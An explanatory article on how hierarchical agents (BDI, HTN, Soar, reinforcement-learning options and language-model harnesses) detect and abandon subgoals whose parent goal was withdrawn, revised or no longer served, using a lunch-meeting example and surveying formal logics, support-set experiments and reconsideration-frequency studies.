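# Abandoning subgoals when the parent goal changes in hierarchical agents

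## What it means to abandon a subgoal because its parent changed

A hierarchical agent is a computer program or robot that pursues a large goal by breaking it into smaller ones, called subgoals. The top goal is usually somebody's request, and the agent adopts each subgoal only because it expects it to serve the goal above, its parent. Requests and circumstances can change, often while several subgoals are under way. The agent then has to work out which subgoals no longer serve a purpose, stop work on those, and continue with the rest. To abandon a subgoal is to stop pursuing it because nobody wants the result any longer, whether or not the agent could still achieve it.

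Suppose an agent is preparing an in-person lunch meeting for 20 people. It has four subgoals: book a room, order food, print name cards and confirm the guest list. It has booked the room in the building's calendar and is halfway through an order with a caterer. Twelve guests have replied, and the agent will print the name cards once the list is final. Then the organiser moves the meeting to video. The food and name cards are now pointless. The room is too, but the existing booking keeps other people out until someone releases it. The agent still needs to confirm the guest list, because a video meeting also has to reach the right 20 people.

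### Goals, plans and the agents that use them

A goal describes a state of affairs to bring about, and a plan is a method for bringing it about. In *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) arrange goals and plans in alternating layers of a goal–plan tree. A goal is achieved if any one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals do. In the lunch example, "hold the meeting" is a goal with at least two possible plans, in person and by video. The food order is a subgoal of the in-person plan and has no other connection to the meeting.

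Several research traditions build agents of this shape, in rather different ways.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent acts on explicit beliefs about the world, goals, and plans that it usually takes from a library. An intention is a goal or plan the agent has committed to. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) represents an intention as a stack, with the plan for the original goal at the bottom and the plans for its subgoals above it. On each cycle, the paper's interpreter checks the stack from the bottom up for goals it can drop, because dropping a goal also removes everything above it.

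A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner splits a task into simpler subtasks until only directly executable actions remain. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, use one to direct a simulated rescue boat. A method (a rule for splitting a task) turns "explore the coast" into a full or partial circuit of the island, depending on how much the boat has already surveyed. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) defines a decomposition tree that records this splitting, with the initial task at the root, the actions at the leaves and the intermediate tasks in between. The finished plan contains only the sequence of actions, so an agent that keeps the plan but discards the tree no longer has a record of what each action was for.

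In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its behaviour from rewards, an option is a skill that can last for many steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an option as a triple (I, π, β): the set I of states in which the skill can start, the policy π that chooses actions while it runs, and the function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A higher-level policy often chooses among options, as the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes.

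A language-model scaffold is the software that gives a language model tools, memory, plans and sub-agents (separate agent runs that carry out part of the task). Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, prefer to call this whole layer the "harness", because "scaffold" in its narrower sense means only the part that developers assemble before a run, which is hard to separate from the rest in practice. One of the layer's eight components in their scheme, orchestration and planning, covers both how the agent splits a task and when it stops. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), sub-agents can improve the splitting but require extra coordination and communication.

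### Three changes above a subgoal

What ties a subgoal to its parent? Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, give a definition that makes the tie explicit. To intend an end p, on their account, an agent needs

- a chosen goal that p come about,
- a chosen goal of doing some act A, and
- the belief that doing A is a means to p.

They offer this as an analysis of intention, not cancellation, but the definition shows how the reason for A can disappear. Someone may withdraw p or replace it with a different end, or p may remain while the belief that A serves it stops being true.

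The simplest case is withdrawal of the parent goal. If the organiser calls off the meeting, all four subgoals, including the guest list, lose their purpose at once. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar case in an office. Alice plans to attend a conference, and her software assistant has obtained an administrative number for her paper, asked her manager to clear it for publication and begun tracking the writing. When Alice finds that she cannot travel, she tells the assistant to abort the whole task. The assistant must also drop the request to her manager, because it served only the conference.

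A revision changes the parent goal without removing it, and the amount of earlier work it invalidates varies widely. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an agent that is looking for a hotel and has run a search, filtered the results by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user also asks for reviews, all three results stay valid and the agent adds a step. If the user no longer cares about luxury, the agent drops the rating filter. If the user would rather stay near the airport, the location and rating filters are both out of date, even though the user never mentioned ratings, because the agent applied the rating filter to hotels in the wrong part of town. The wording of a revision therefore does not show how far down the tree its effects extend.

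Sometimes an agent can't tell whether the goal has changed until it gathers more information. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, includes conditional revisions. In one example, a user wants a daytime flight but will accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to compare prices to know whether the flight must still be in the daytime.

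In the remaining case, the parent goal stays the same but the subgoal no longer helps achieve it. Suppose the meeting is still an in-person lunch, but the agent learns that the canteen supplies food with every room booking. The agent then no longer needs to order from a caterer. In an example from Harland and colleagues, Alice is promoted and no longer needs clearance from her manager. The assistant should cancel its request to the manager, but the goal of obtaining clearance remains active, and the assistant can now achieve it by registering a form.

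Broken links are easy to miss because the agent receives no message about them. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, describe simulated fighter pilots that count the aircraft nearby when they intercept an enemy. If enemy planes outnumber friendly ones, the pilot chooses a defensive attack and starts the necessary manoeuvres. An enemy plane may then flee and leave the numbers equal. The order to intercept has not changed, but the pilot's own rules now call for an offensive attack. Unless some mechanism removes the old count from memory, the defensive manoeuvres continue.

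Which of the three descriptions fits can depend on the level of the goal tree. The move to video replaces the goal "hold an in-person lunch", but it only changes the method for the goal one level up, "get these 20 people talking". This matters because the higher goal is the reason to keep the guest list. An agent that looked only at the immediate parent would see that the in-person lunch was off and clear away everything below it, including the guest list, the one subgoal it still needed.

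### How abandonment differs from failure

A goal fails when the agent cannot achieve it but somebody still wants it. If the caterer cannot deliver on the day, the guests still have to eat, so the agent should try another caterer. If no caterer can deliver, the food subgoal fails, and the failure passes up to the in-person plan, where the agent might consider a restaurant instead. Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish failure, which leaves the need in place and travels up the tree, from aborting, which removes the need and travels down from the top. After the move to video, the agent should stop the order even if the caterer can deliver, and it should not look for another caterer.

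A failed goal can be adopted again because the need for it remains. In the formal model of *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, an agent that has adopted a goal at another agent's request stays committed to it unless the requester cancels it or the agent comes to believe it is impossible. If the agent later finds that it was wrong about the impossibility, it may adopt the goal again. When a lunch is cancelled, the need for catering goes with it, so there is no reason to resume the booking even if the caterer calls back to offer a free slot.

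Confusing the two has practical consequences, because many mechanisms for dropping goals check only the goal itself. Wray and Laird list three grounds for giving up an intention: the agent has achieved the goal, has recognised failure, or has recognised that the intention is no longer desired. The rescue-boat agent of Rizzo and colleagues covers the first two, testing each goal for success and unachievability and dropping it when either test is met. The half-finished food order meets neither test after the move to video, because the food has not arrived and nothing prevents it from arriving. A designer could add "the meeting is no longer in person" to the order's conditions by hand. The formal agent language that Thangarajah and colleagues use allows this, since its failure condition covers goals that have become irrelevant as well as impossible ones. But the designer would then have to foresee,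 for every subgoal, every change at any higher level that could make it pointless. Wray and Laird, who looked at hand-written knowledge of this sort, call the work tedious, costly and often incomplete.

Both directions can also occur in a single episode. Suppose that no room in the building holds 20 people. The room subgoal fails, which makes the in-person plan fail, and the food and name cards are no longer needed even though the organiser has not changed the request. Thangarajah and colleagues describe the same pattern in Alice's office. She discovers a fatal flaw in her results, so the writing fails, and the assistant should abort the clearance request that was running alongside it. An agent that can handle only explicit cancellations from its user will miss these cases.

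### The two opposite errors

When a higher goal changes, an agent can go wrong by pursuing a stale subgoal, one whose justification has gone or changed, or by dropping a subgoal it still needs. In the first case, lunch for 20 arrives at an empty room. In the second, the agent discards the guest list along with the catering, and eight people never hear about the video call. Either error is easy to avoid on its own, because an agent can ignore every change to avoid dropping anything it needs, or clear everything and start again to avoid working from a stale result.

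Chowdhury tested such blunt policies on 1,080 simulated changes of mind in a travel-planning benchmark. Finishing the old plan regardless answered the wrong request every time. Reusing all earlier results while planning for the new request gave a correct answer in 67% of cases, but failed in all 360 cases where the user had replaced the original preferences. Starting again was always correct, but averaged 119.15 on the benchmark's cost measure. Keeping exactly the results that were still valid averaged 67.95, which is 43% less. The changes came from templates rather than real users, so the exact percentage should not be assumed to hold in other settings. An agent that restarts at least redoes the work it dropped. Dropping too much does more harm when the agent never redoes that work, as when it drops the guest list and doesn't rebuild it.

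Current agents do not handle revised goals reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave five recent models 181 web tasks in which the user added or replaced requirements along the way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, meeting every requirement in 43.1% of tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 28.2%. A language model judged that each agent's behaviour just after a revision fitted the new request 67% to 69% of the time. Stale subgoals are probably only part of the explanation, because many of the tasks are long and hard in themselves, and a requirement counts as missed if the agent never reached the stage at which the user would have stated it. The scores also don't establish that replacing a requirement is harder for an agent than adding one, because all five models did worse with unconditional replacements than with additions on the shorter tasks but better on the longer ones.

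### The steps of the job

For the agent with the lunch meeting, the work runs roughly as follows.

1. Record why each subgoal exists, so that the food order has a visible connection to the in-person plan.
2. Check the parent goal often enough to notice the move to video before the caterer starts cooking, but not so often that checking crowds out the work.
3. Interrupt a skill that is still running, if its own stopping rule takes no account of the change.
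4. Decide which subgoals survive under the new plan, and in what form. The guests now need a link instead of a room number.
5. Cancel the others in a sound order and clean up after them, which includes releasing the room.
6. Bring any physical movement to a safe stop. A robot that is carrying a tray of glasses to the meeting room cannot simply go limp.
7. Tell any other agents that share the goal, or they will carry on with their own parts of it.

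Language-model agents go through the same steps, but the record of a goal may be spread over a conversation, a plan file and several sub-agents. Whatever the design, someone has to test whether the agent drops its stale subgoals. It is harder to say how far success at this bears on corrigibility, the willingness to let authorised people correct, redirect or shut down the agent, because the topmost goal, unlike every subgoal in the lunch example, serves no goal above it.

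## Recording why each subgoal exists

An agent cannot tell that the food order has lost its purpose unless it has a record of that purpose. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents one of the first logical theories of intention and addresses this problem by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

### A goal that names its reason

The theory's basic notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate it as follows, for an agent x and a goal p:

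```
P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
    ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )
```

BEL marks what the agent believes, CHOOSE marks what it has chosen, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. The first line requires the agent to have chosen that p come true later and to believe that p is not true yet. The second line allows the agent to stop choosing p only after it comes to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

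This rule makes the assistant too persistent in the lunch meeting example. After the meeting moves to video, the food order is neither achieved nor impossible, so the assistant has to continue with it.

Cohen and Levesque therefore also let an agent adopt an intention relative to other goals and beliefs. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write this relativised goal with an extra place, q, for the reason (their version differs slightly from the one in the journal article):

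```
PGOAL(x, p, q) ≡ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)
    ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p) )
```

GOAL works roughly like CHOOSE, and ◇p means that p is true now or later. In words, x believes that p is false, wants p to be true at some point, and keeps wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q is false.

For a subgoal, q is typically the statement that the agent has the parent goal. The assistant would hold "lunch for 20 is in the room" relative to "I have the goal of an in-person lunch". If the organiser moves the meeting to video and the assistant drops the goal of an in-person lunch, it believes q is false and can drop the subgoal through the third exit. The reason can also include a belief. If q is "I have the goal of an in-person lunch, and the room does not come with food", the assistant will also believe q is false when it learns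 that the canteen feeds everyone who books a room, even though the lunch is still on.

The third exit, however, allows the agent to drop the goal without requiring it to. UNTIL constrains the agent only before it acquires one of the three beliefs. This makes little difference for the first two. An agent that believes p is true no longer meets the definition, and an agent that believes p is impossible cannot keep wanting it, because goals in this logic must be consistent with beliefs. No such rule covers q, so an assistant that knows the lunch is off and keeps ordering food still satisfies the definition.

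The same gap can occur at higher levels. Levesque and colleagues link goals in a chain, in which each goal's q names the goal directly above it. If the organiser cancels the meeting, the food order's q stays true until the assistant drops the in-person lunch, and the definition doesn't require the assistant to drop the lunch either.

Published criticism of the theory has concentrated on other faults. Creel and colleagues describe three that Munindar Singh identified in 1992. First, the theory implies that, under certain conditions, a persistent goal will come true even if the agent never acts on it. Second, an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires it to believe that the action has not yet been done. Third, an agent cannot act on two intentions at once unless it knows beforehand how to interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues address the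 first problem by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever, and the third by introducing a weaker kind of intention that does not require a complete plan.

To solve the second problem, they attach an expected outcome to each action, so that a lumberjack can intend one chop after another because each is meant to cut deeper than the last. An agent should record the expected outcome too. Suppose the assistant emails the eight guests who have not replied, and a week later emails the three who are still silent. Writing "send reminder so that these three reply" instead of just "send reminder" distinguishes the second email from the first, and lets the assistant see that the reminder is pointless once those three have replied.

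### Storing a subgoal together with its parent

Khan and Lespérance turn the permission into a requirement in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*. Their agent keeps its goals in a list of numbered priority levels. When it adopts ψ as a subgoal of φ, it adds a new level, lower in priority than the parent's, that contains "φ and ψ" rather than ψ alone. When it drops φ, it clears every level whose contents imply φ. Since "φ and ψ" implies φ, the agent drops the subgoal at the same time, without a separate decision.

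Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent that wants always to be rich. It adopts working hard as a subgoal of being rich, and being energetic as a subgoal of working hard. Its list of goals then has one level for "rich", one for "rich and hard-working" and one for "rich, hard-working and energetic". If the agent drops working hard, it clears the last two levels and keeps the first, because being rich does not imply working hard. They prove that, in general, dropping a parent goal removes its subgoals, except where the result has become inevitable anyway, and that dropping a subgoal leaves its parent in place.

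The logic also separates dropping a goal from setting it aside. The same agent would like a PhD but knows this is incompatible with being rich, which has priority. The PhD therefore stays on the list as an inactive goal, and becomes active if the agent goes bankrupt. Subgoals also follow their parents here, because whatever conflicts with φ also conflicts with "φ and ψ". In the lunch meeting example, if the assistant shelves the lunch because a more urgent task needs the same afternoon, the food order should become inactive and perhaps return. If the organiser withdraws the lunch, the assistant should drop it, so that the food order doesn't become active again when the afternoon is free.

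How often an agent should check its reasons is a separate question from how it records them. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, the agent recalculates its best set of goals after every action, and Khan and Lespérance (2010) accept that this could be called a waste of resources. Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, adds a second kind of agent, which keeps its current intentions even when a conflicting goal of higher priority becomes achievable.

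A bigger limitation here is that "φ and ψ" records which parent a subgoal has but not why the subgoal was supposed to help. When the canteen turns out to supply the food, the caterer's order is no longer needed, but "in-person lunch and caterer's order" stays on the list because the in-person lunch is still a goal. The relativised goal can cover this case, but only if the designer included the belief about the canteen in q at the start.

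### Facts a subtask picks up on the way

Often nobody could have recorded the right belief at the start, because the subtask comes to depend on it only after work has begun. Wray and Laird address this problem in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*. They use Soar, a system for building agents from if-then rules that gives each active subtask its own area of memory.

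Such an agent stores two kinds of conclusion, entailments and assumptions. Each entailment comes with a record of the facts that led to it, and a truth maintenance system retracts it as soon as those facts no longer support it. The system does not retract assumptions, which the agent treats as true until a rule removes them. An agent needs assumptions to remember things that are no longer in view, to reason about hypothetical cases and to keep a running total.

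The fighter pilot's aircraft count is a running total. To produce it, the pilot has to work out which side each aircraft is on, remember the answers, and leave out non-combatants. The pilot can't do all this in a single inference from the current radar picture, so the count is an assumption, and it stays in memory even after an enemy plane flees and makes it wrong. The defensive attack depends on the count and the turn to a new heading depends on the attack, so each step still has the support of the step above it. The error can also affect friendly pilots in the same fight, who may be expecting an offensive attack.

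The food order could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the assistant finds three vegetarians in the replies so far and notes "three vegetarian meals" in its working memory for the order. A fourth vegetarian then replies. The lunch and the order are both still on, but the note is out of date, and nothing connects it to the list of replies.

### Four ways to keep the record

Wray and Laird compare four remedies. The first is rules that a designer writes by hand, such as one that might delete the vegetarian note whenever a new reply arrives. Here too, the designer has to foresee every relevant change higher up. TacAir-Soar, the full combat program, has over 450 subtasks and sometimes stacks more than ten of them. Gaps in the rules are likely at that size, and Wray and Laird report that agents with such gaps fail in ways that are hard to understand or reproduce. All four methods need some hand-written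 rules to keep the assumptions within a single subtask consistent with one another.

The second remedy gives every assumption a justification of its own:

1. When the agent draws a conclusion inside a subtask, the system looks at the facts that produced it.
2. If a fact belongs to a higher level, the system adds it to the new conclusion's list of reasons.
3. If a fact belongs to the same subtask, the system copies that fact's own list of higher-level reasons instead.
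4. When a higher-level reason disappears, the system retracts only the assumptions that depended on it.

This is the most precise of the four. A fourth vegetarian would remove the note about meals but keep the caterer's name and the delivery time. But it requires a lot of bookkeeping. In the worst case, the work of building all the lists in a subtask grows with the square of the number of conclusions in it. The system also has to keep old assumptions after newer ones replace them, in case the newer ones are withdrawn and the old ones become valid again.

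An approach that takes less work is to justify the subtask as a whole. Its support set is the higher-level facts and goals that led the agent to start it, and when any of them stops holding, the system deletes the subtask and everything in its memory. In the third remedy, the support set is fixed when the subtask starts. Soar originally worked like this, and so did the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI system in which the designer lists the conditions that must hold while a subtask runs. The food order's support set would include "the lunch is in person", so the system would delete the order when the lunch moved to video. The set would not include the list of vegetarians, because the assistant hadn't consulted it when it started the order. A designer could list every fact the subtask might use, but then changes in facts that rarely matter would keep interrupting it.

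The fourth proposal, Wray and Laird's own, lets the support set grow. Whenever the subtask makes an assumption, the system finds the higher-level facts behind it and adds them to the set. It examines each conclusion only once, so the work for a subtask grows at most in proportion to the number of conclusions. After the assistant notes three vegetarian meals, the list of vegetarians is part of the support for the whole order. When a fourth vegetarian replies, the system removes the entire order subtask, including the caterer's name and the delivery time, and the assistant has to start it again.

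How much work this method discards unnecessarily depends on how well the designer has divided up the task. If everything in a subtask depends on much the same facts, most of it would have to go anyway when those facts change. If the subtask mixes unrelated matters, a small change to one of them wipes out the work on the rest. Wray and Laird regard this as useful pressure on designers, who can see which subtasks keep restarting and split them. Their argument is fair for reasoning that a computer can redo in milliseconds, but weaker when the subtask has involved an action such as phoning a caterer.

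The growing support set also makes it hard to keep facts inside a subtask, because they disappear with it. Facts that must outlast their subtask, such as the room booking, have to be stored at the top level, where nothing above can remove them. If the booking is recorded only in the room subtask, the move to video deletes the record but leaves the booking in the building's calendar, and no agent has a record that it needs to be released.

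The support set tracks only the facts that the agent's reasoning used, so the method won't prompt the agent to think about a change, even if the agent must do so to see that a subtask is pointless. Wray and Laird therefore call their method a partial form of reconsideration. They also discuss an alternative, rationale-based monitoring, which tracks the facts behind a plan and alerts the planner when one changes. The planner then decides whether the change matters, which avoids needless restarts but requires deliberation each time.

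### What the experiments found

Wray and Laird gave up on the individual justifications because they took too much time and memory. In a flight simulator called Air-Soar, they at least doubled the run time. The number of stored justifications also kept growing throughout each manoeuvre, and some manoeuvres lasted for minutes.

They then compared the growing support set with the fixed one in two settings. In the first, an agent with a simulated gripper had to build a tower from three blocks, starting from each of 981 arrangements. The second was a smaller version of the combat program, in which a lead aircraft and its wing flew a ten-minute patrol and intercepted an enemy. All figures below except the rule counts are averages.

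| | Fixed support set | Growing support set |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks: rules | 188 | 175 |
| Blocks: decisions | 87.1 | 141.1 |
| Blocks: rule firings | 720 | 856 |
| Blocks: CPU time (ms) | 413 | 392 |
| Combat: rules | 591 | 539 |
| Lead aircraft: rule firings | 2,438 | 2,064 |
| Lead aircraft: CPU time (ms) | 1,683 | 1,030 |
| Wing aircraft: rule firings | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Wing aircraft: CPU time (ms) | 12,576 | 2,175 |

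The extra work caused by restarting is easiest to see in the blocks world. Nothing there moved unless the agent moved it, so Wray and Laird expected little benefit. The agent made 62% more decisions because picking up a block changed the facts that its current subtask depended on, and it had to select the subtask again. CPU time still fell slightly. Wray and Laird attribute this to the new rules needing less computation to match against memory, and warn that other domains may not show the same effect.

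The wing's CPU time fell to about a sixth of its previous level, mostly because the new design eliminated duplicate steering commands rather than because of the support set itself. Under the old design, each subtask kept its own record of the commands it had issued, so two subtasks could issue the same command undetected. The new design forced those records up to the top level, where every subtask could read them, and the duplicates stopped. The wing gained most because it spends its time following the lead through turns and issues far more commands than the lead does. The lead's 39% reduction is probably a better guide to what another agent might gain, though that figure also includes some of the same effect and some luck with rule matching.

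The number of hand-written rules that the method made unnecessary is a more direct measure of its success. In the combat program, Wray and Laird deleted 44 rules that had served only to keep assumptions consistent across levels, and they needed no new ones of that kind. The conversion was still laborious. About 40% of the original rules needed some change, although many were only moved from one subtask to another.

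Some rules needed changing because they had relied on the inconsistency. To get closer to another aircraft, a pilot agent calculates headings and collision courses, which it must clear away before it pursues a different aircraft. The old clean-up rule fired when the subtask was still selected but its starting conditions no longer held. Under the new design, the subtask vanished as soon as those conditions failed, so the clean-up rule never ran. Wray and Laird had to tie the calculations to the subtask's starting conditions so that they would disappear with the subtask.

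In a more dramatic failure, the pilot fired every missile it had. The original launch subtask pressed the fire button and then counted a few seconds while the missile cleared the aircraft. The subtask could start only if no missile was already in the air. Launching a missile made that condition false, so the system deleted the subtask before the count began. The pilot never reached the stage of guiding the missile, so it kept selecting the launch again. Wray and Laird fixed this by making the wait a separate subtask. With the launch split into smaller steps that changes in the situation could interrupt, the average time from the enemy coming into range to the launch rose from 0.268 to 0.945 seconds. They judged the delay tactically harmless and attributed part of it to more accurate aiming.

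The condition for starting a subgoal can differ from the reason for continuing it. For example, "no room is booked yet" is a sensible condition for starting to book a room, but it becomes false once the booking goes in, when the assistant still has to send the confirmation. If the assistant had recorded that condition as the reason for the subgoal, it would abandon the subgoal before sending the confirmation.

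The extra caution helped in a further test, in which Wray and Laird moved a block while the agent was working. The designer of the original rules had never expected this. The agent with the fixed support set failed, but the other dropped the subtask that no longer made sense and chose a suitable new one, with no additional knowledge about moving blocks.

### When a subgoal serves two parents

The guest list supports both the in-person lunch, because the caterer needs numbers, and the larger goal of getting the right 20 people to talk. If the agent drops only one of these parent goals, it should keep the guest list.

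Wray and Laird describe the equivalent problem for a single assumption. The assumption first depends on facts A, B and C. Later the situation changes, and C, D and E would also be enough to support it. If A then stops being true, the assumption is still sound, and a system with individual justifications has to look for other support before retracting anything. The growing support set skips this check, pools all five facts, and deletes the subtask if any one of them is lost. In Soar, the agent would usually just derive the same conclusion again. An assistant that treated the guest list this way would discard it on the move to video, and might then write to 20 people, 12 of whom had already answered.

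Khan and Lespérance's logic also handles subgoals with several parents awkwardly. They say that their rules for goal change allow such subgoals, but their formal definition of a subgoal assumes only one parent. Their adoption rule also bars an agent from adopting a goal it already has, so an assistant that had taken on the guest list for the sake of the lunch could not later use that rule to record "right people talking" as a second parent. If it could, their way of storing goals would work well enough. With "lunch and guest list" on one level and "right people talking and guest list" on another, dropping the lunch would clear the first level and leave the second.

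The agent should therefore record a separate entry for each parent, naming the parent and listing the beliefs that make the subgoal useful to it. An entry lapses if any of its beliefs becomes false, and the subgoal is stale only when no entry is left. In the notation of the relativised goal, q for Wray and Laird's example would be (A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (C ∧ D ∧ E). For the guest list, the first entry might contain "the organiser wants the meeting", "the meeting is an in-person lunch" and "the caterer needs numbers", and the second "the organiser wants the meeting" and "the assistant has to reach these 20 people". The move to video ends only the first entry. If the organiser calls the meeting off, the belief that both entries share becomes false, so both lapse and the guest list is stale.

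## Choosing how often to check the parent goal

A record of reasons helps only if the agent looks at it, and looking takes time. The assistant could reread the organiser's messages before filling in each line of the caterer's order form, or only after it has placed the order. How long this takes also depends on the question. Checking whether the organiser still wants an in-person lunch may take one glance at a calendar entry. Deciding whether an in-person lunch is still the best way to get these 20 people talking may take longer than placing the order, because the assistant has to reopen the choice itself, which is called reconsideration.

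### Why an agent should not reconsider everything

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the classic argument against constant reconsideration. An agent needs time to think, and the world can change while it does so, so it can't weigh every possible action at every moment. A plan reduces how much it has to consider. Once the assistant has settled on lunch in the meeting room, it only has to work out how to get food there, and it can ignore options that conflict with the plan, such as lending the room to another team. If it reconsidered the plan at every step, it would have to weigh those options again. But no agent can foresee everything, so it must sometimes reconsider its plans.

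Bratman and colleagues propose a filter that takes little computation and discards any option in conflict with the agent's plans. They also propose an override that lets a conflicting option through if it meets the designer's conditions. An option that gets through makes the agent deliberate but doesn't itself replace the plan. They call the agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it does not.

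Their example is Rosie, a robot that arrives to repair a computer display with a replacement picture tube. If Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast off, reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because adjusting the contrast is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, and repair is only slightly better than replacement, the benefit may not justify the time spent comparing the two. Rosie might also notice a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought. It should ignore the spare if comparing the tubes would delay other important jobs, but not if the comparison would be quick.

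No override can get all such cases right. If it let an option through only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and adopt the option. The designer has to accept some errors, and reducing one kind increases the other. Bratman and colleagues suggest a more cautious override where tubes are expensive and a bolder one where tubes are much alike. They leave open how an agent should monitor its existing plans as its beliefs change, which is the part that matters most when somebody withdraws a parent goal.

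### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents with different degrees of boldness. They used a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where targets called holes appear and vanish, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. The cautious agent replanned after every step, an intermediate agent after four steps, and the bold agent only after finishing its whole plan. They varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed, and ran five games for each data point.

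Bold agents did best when planning was slow or the world changed slowly, because frequent replanning then used up time and seldom turned up anything new. Cautious agents did best when the world changed very fast. In such a Tileworld, a bold agent could spend many steps pursuing a stale subgoal, walking towards a hole that had already vanished.

Kinny and Georgeff then added a trigger that made the agent replan when its target vanished. An agent with this trigger beat one that was blindly committed to its plan, and among agents with the trigger, bold ones beat cautious ones everywhere. This suggests that bold agents had done poorly in fast worlds mainly because they chased holes that had vanished, and much less because they overlooked better ones. An agent can therefore do well by sticking to its plans if it promptly notices when the reason for a plan has gone.

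It is less certain how far this applies to hierarchical agents, because the Tileworld agents planned at only one level. Each hole was a goal itself, so its disappearance is only an analogy for the cancellation of a parent goal. The Tileworld also has nothing like the guest list, which has to be kept even when the lunch is cancelled. Finally, the agent knew the state of the grid without doing any work to find out, whereas the assistant has to open a message to learn that the meeting has moved.

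Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel, match tiles to the shapes of holes and build stockpiles. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps per combination. The most committed agent scored moderately higher than the least committed one, a statistically significant difference except in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage grew as the world sped up and then shrank, but never turned negative. Pollack explains the curve by two opposing effects. A faster world leaves less time for thinking, which favours commitment, but it also makes each missed opportunity more damaging.

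Language-model agents differ in the same way. According to *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), some write a whole plan and revise it only when they meet an obstacle, while others observe and reason before each action. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a result that favours frequent plan updates. It tested a small Llama model on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. When the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of every step, its success rate fell by 14.96%. It took an average of 24.5 steps when it updated every five steps, 18.2 when it updated every two, and fewer still when it updated every step.

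This is compatible with the Tileworld results because the BabyAI grid doesn't change while the model plans, so planning takes computation but doesn't make the agent miss opportunities. *PilotRL* had also trained the model to update at every step, which probably put the slower schedules at a disadvantage. A physical robot's surroundings can change while it plans, and the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) treats how often embodied agents should replan as an open question. It recommends measuring reaction delay, wasted actions and computation as well as success.

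### Policies that depend on the situation

A designer who fixes the schedule in advance has to guess how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide as it goes. They treat deliberation as one more action, which the agent takes only if it expects to gain more from thinking than from the next step of its plan. Working out that gain exactly would be too expensive, so their Tileworld agent uses a rough rule:

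```
if distance to current hole < average distance / new holes:
    take the next step
else:
    deliberate
```

The average distance is the mean distance from the agent to every square on the grid, and "new holes" is an estimate of how many holes have appeared since the agent last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and the estimate is two new holes, the agent keeps heading for a hole 4 squares away but deliberates if the hole is 7 squares away.

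Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent against a bold one and a cautious one. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale of 1 to 80, and lost to it above that. The adaptive agent beat both throughout. When each plan took four time steps to make, the adaptive agent only roughly matched the bold agent's score, though it made far fewer moves. It also abandoned its plans sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world while the agent is planning, so the finished plan goes out of date earlier.

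The rule requires the rate at which holes appear to be known in advance and assumes that it never changes. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge both limits. An assistant rarely has such figures for its organiser. In *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* (2015), van Zee and Icard task their agent with learning from the characteristics of its environment when to think and when to act. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) addresses the same problem for language-model agents. On a small grid, the best policy can also be approximated directly, and Simari and Parsons found that such approximations outperformed BDI agents there.

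Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, objects that the distance rule ignores how much each hole is worth and how close the new ones are. Cariani also doubts that the rule estimates the value of thinking at all, since it depends on only a few convenient features of the grid. A more basic problem for cancellation is that the formula has no term for whether the current hole still exists.

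Cariani's own proposal starts from the complaint that a timetable responds to the passage of time, when what matters is how the world or the agent's wishes have changed. Comparing the overall desirability of every option would respond to those changes, but it would cost about as much as deliberating (unless the agent has already learned a value for each option). Cariani therefore has the agent compare single features that it knows at almost no cost, such as a hole's points or its distance. It reconsiders when, for at least one such feature dᵢ,

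```
dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ
```

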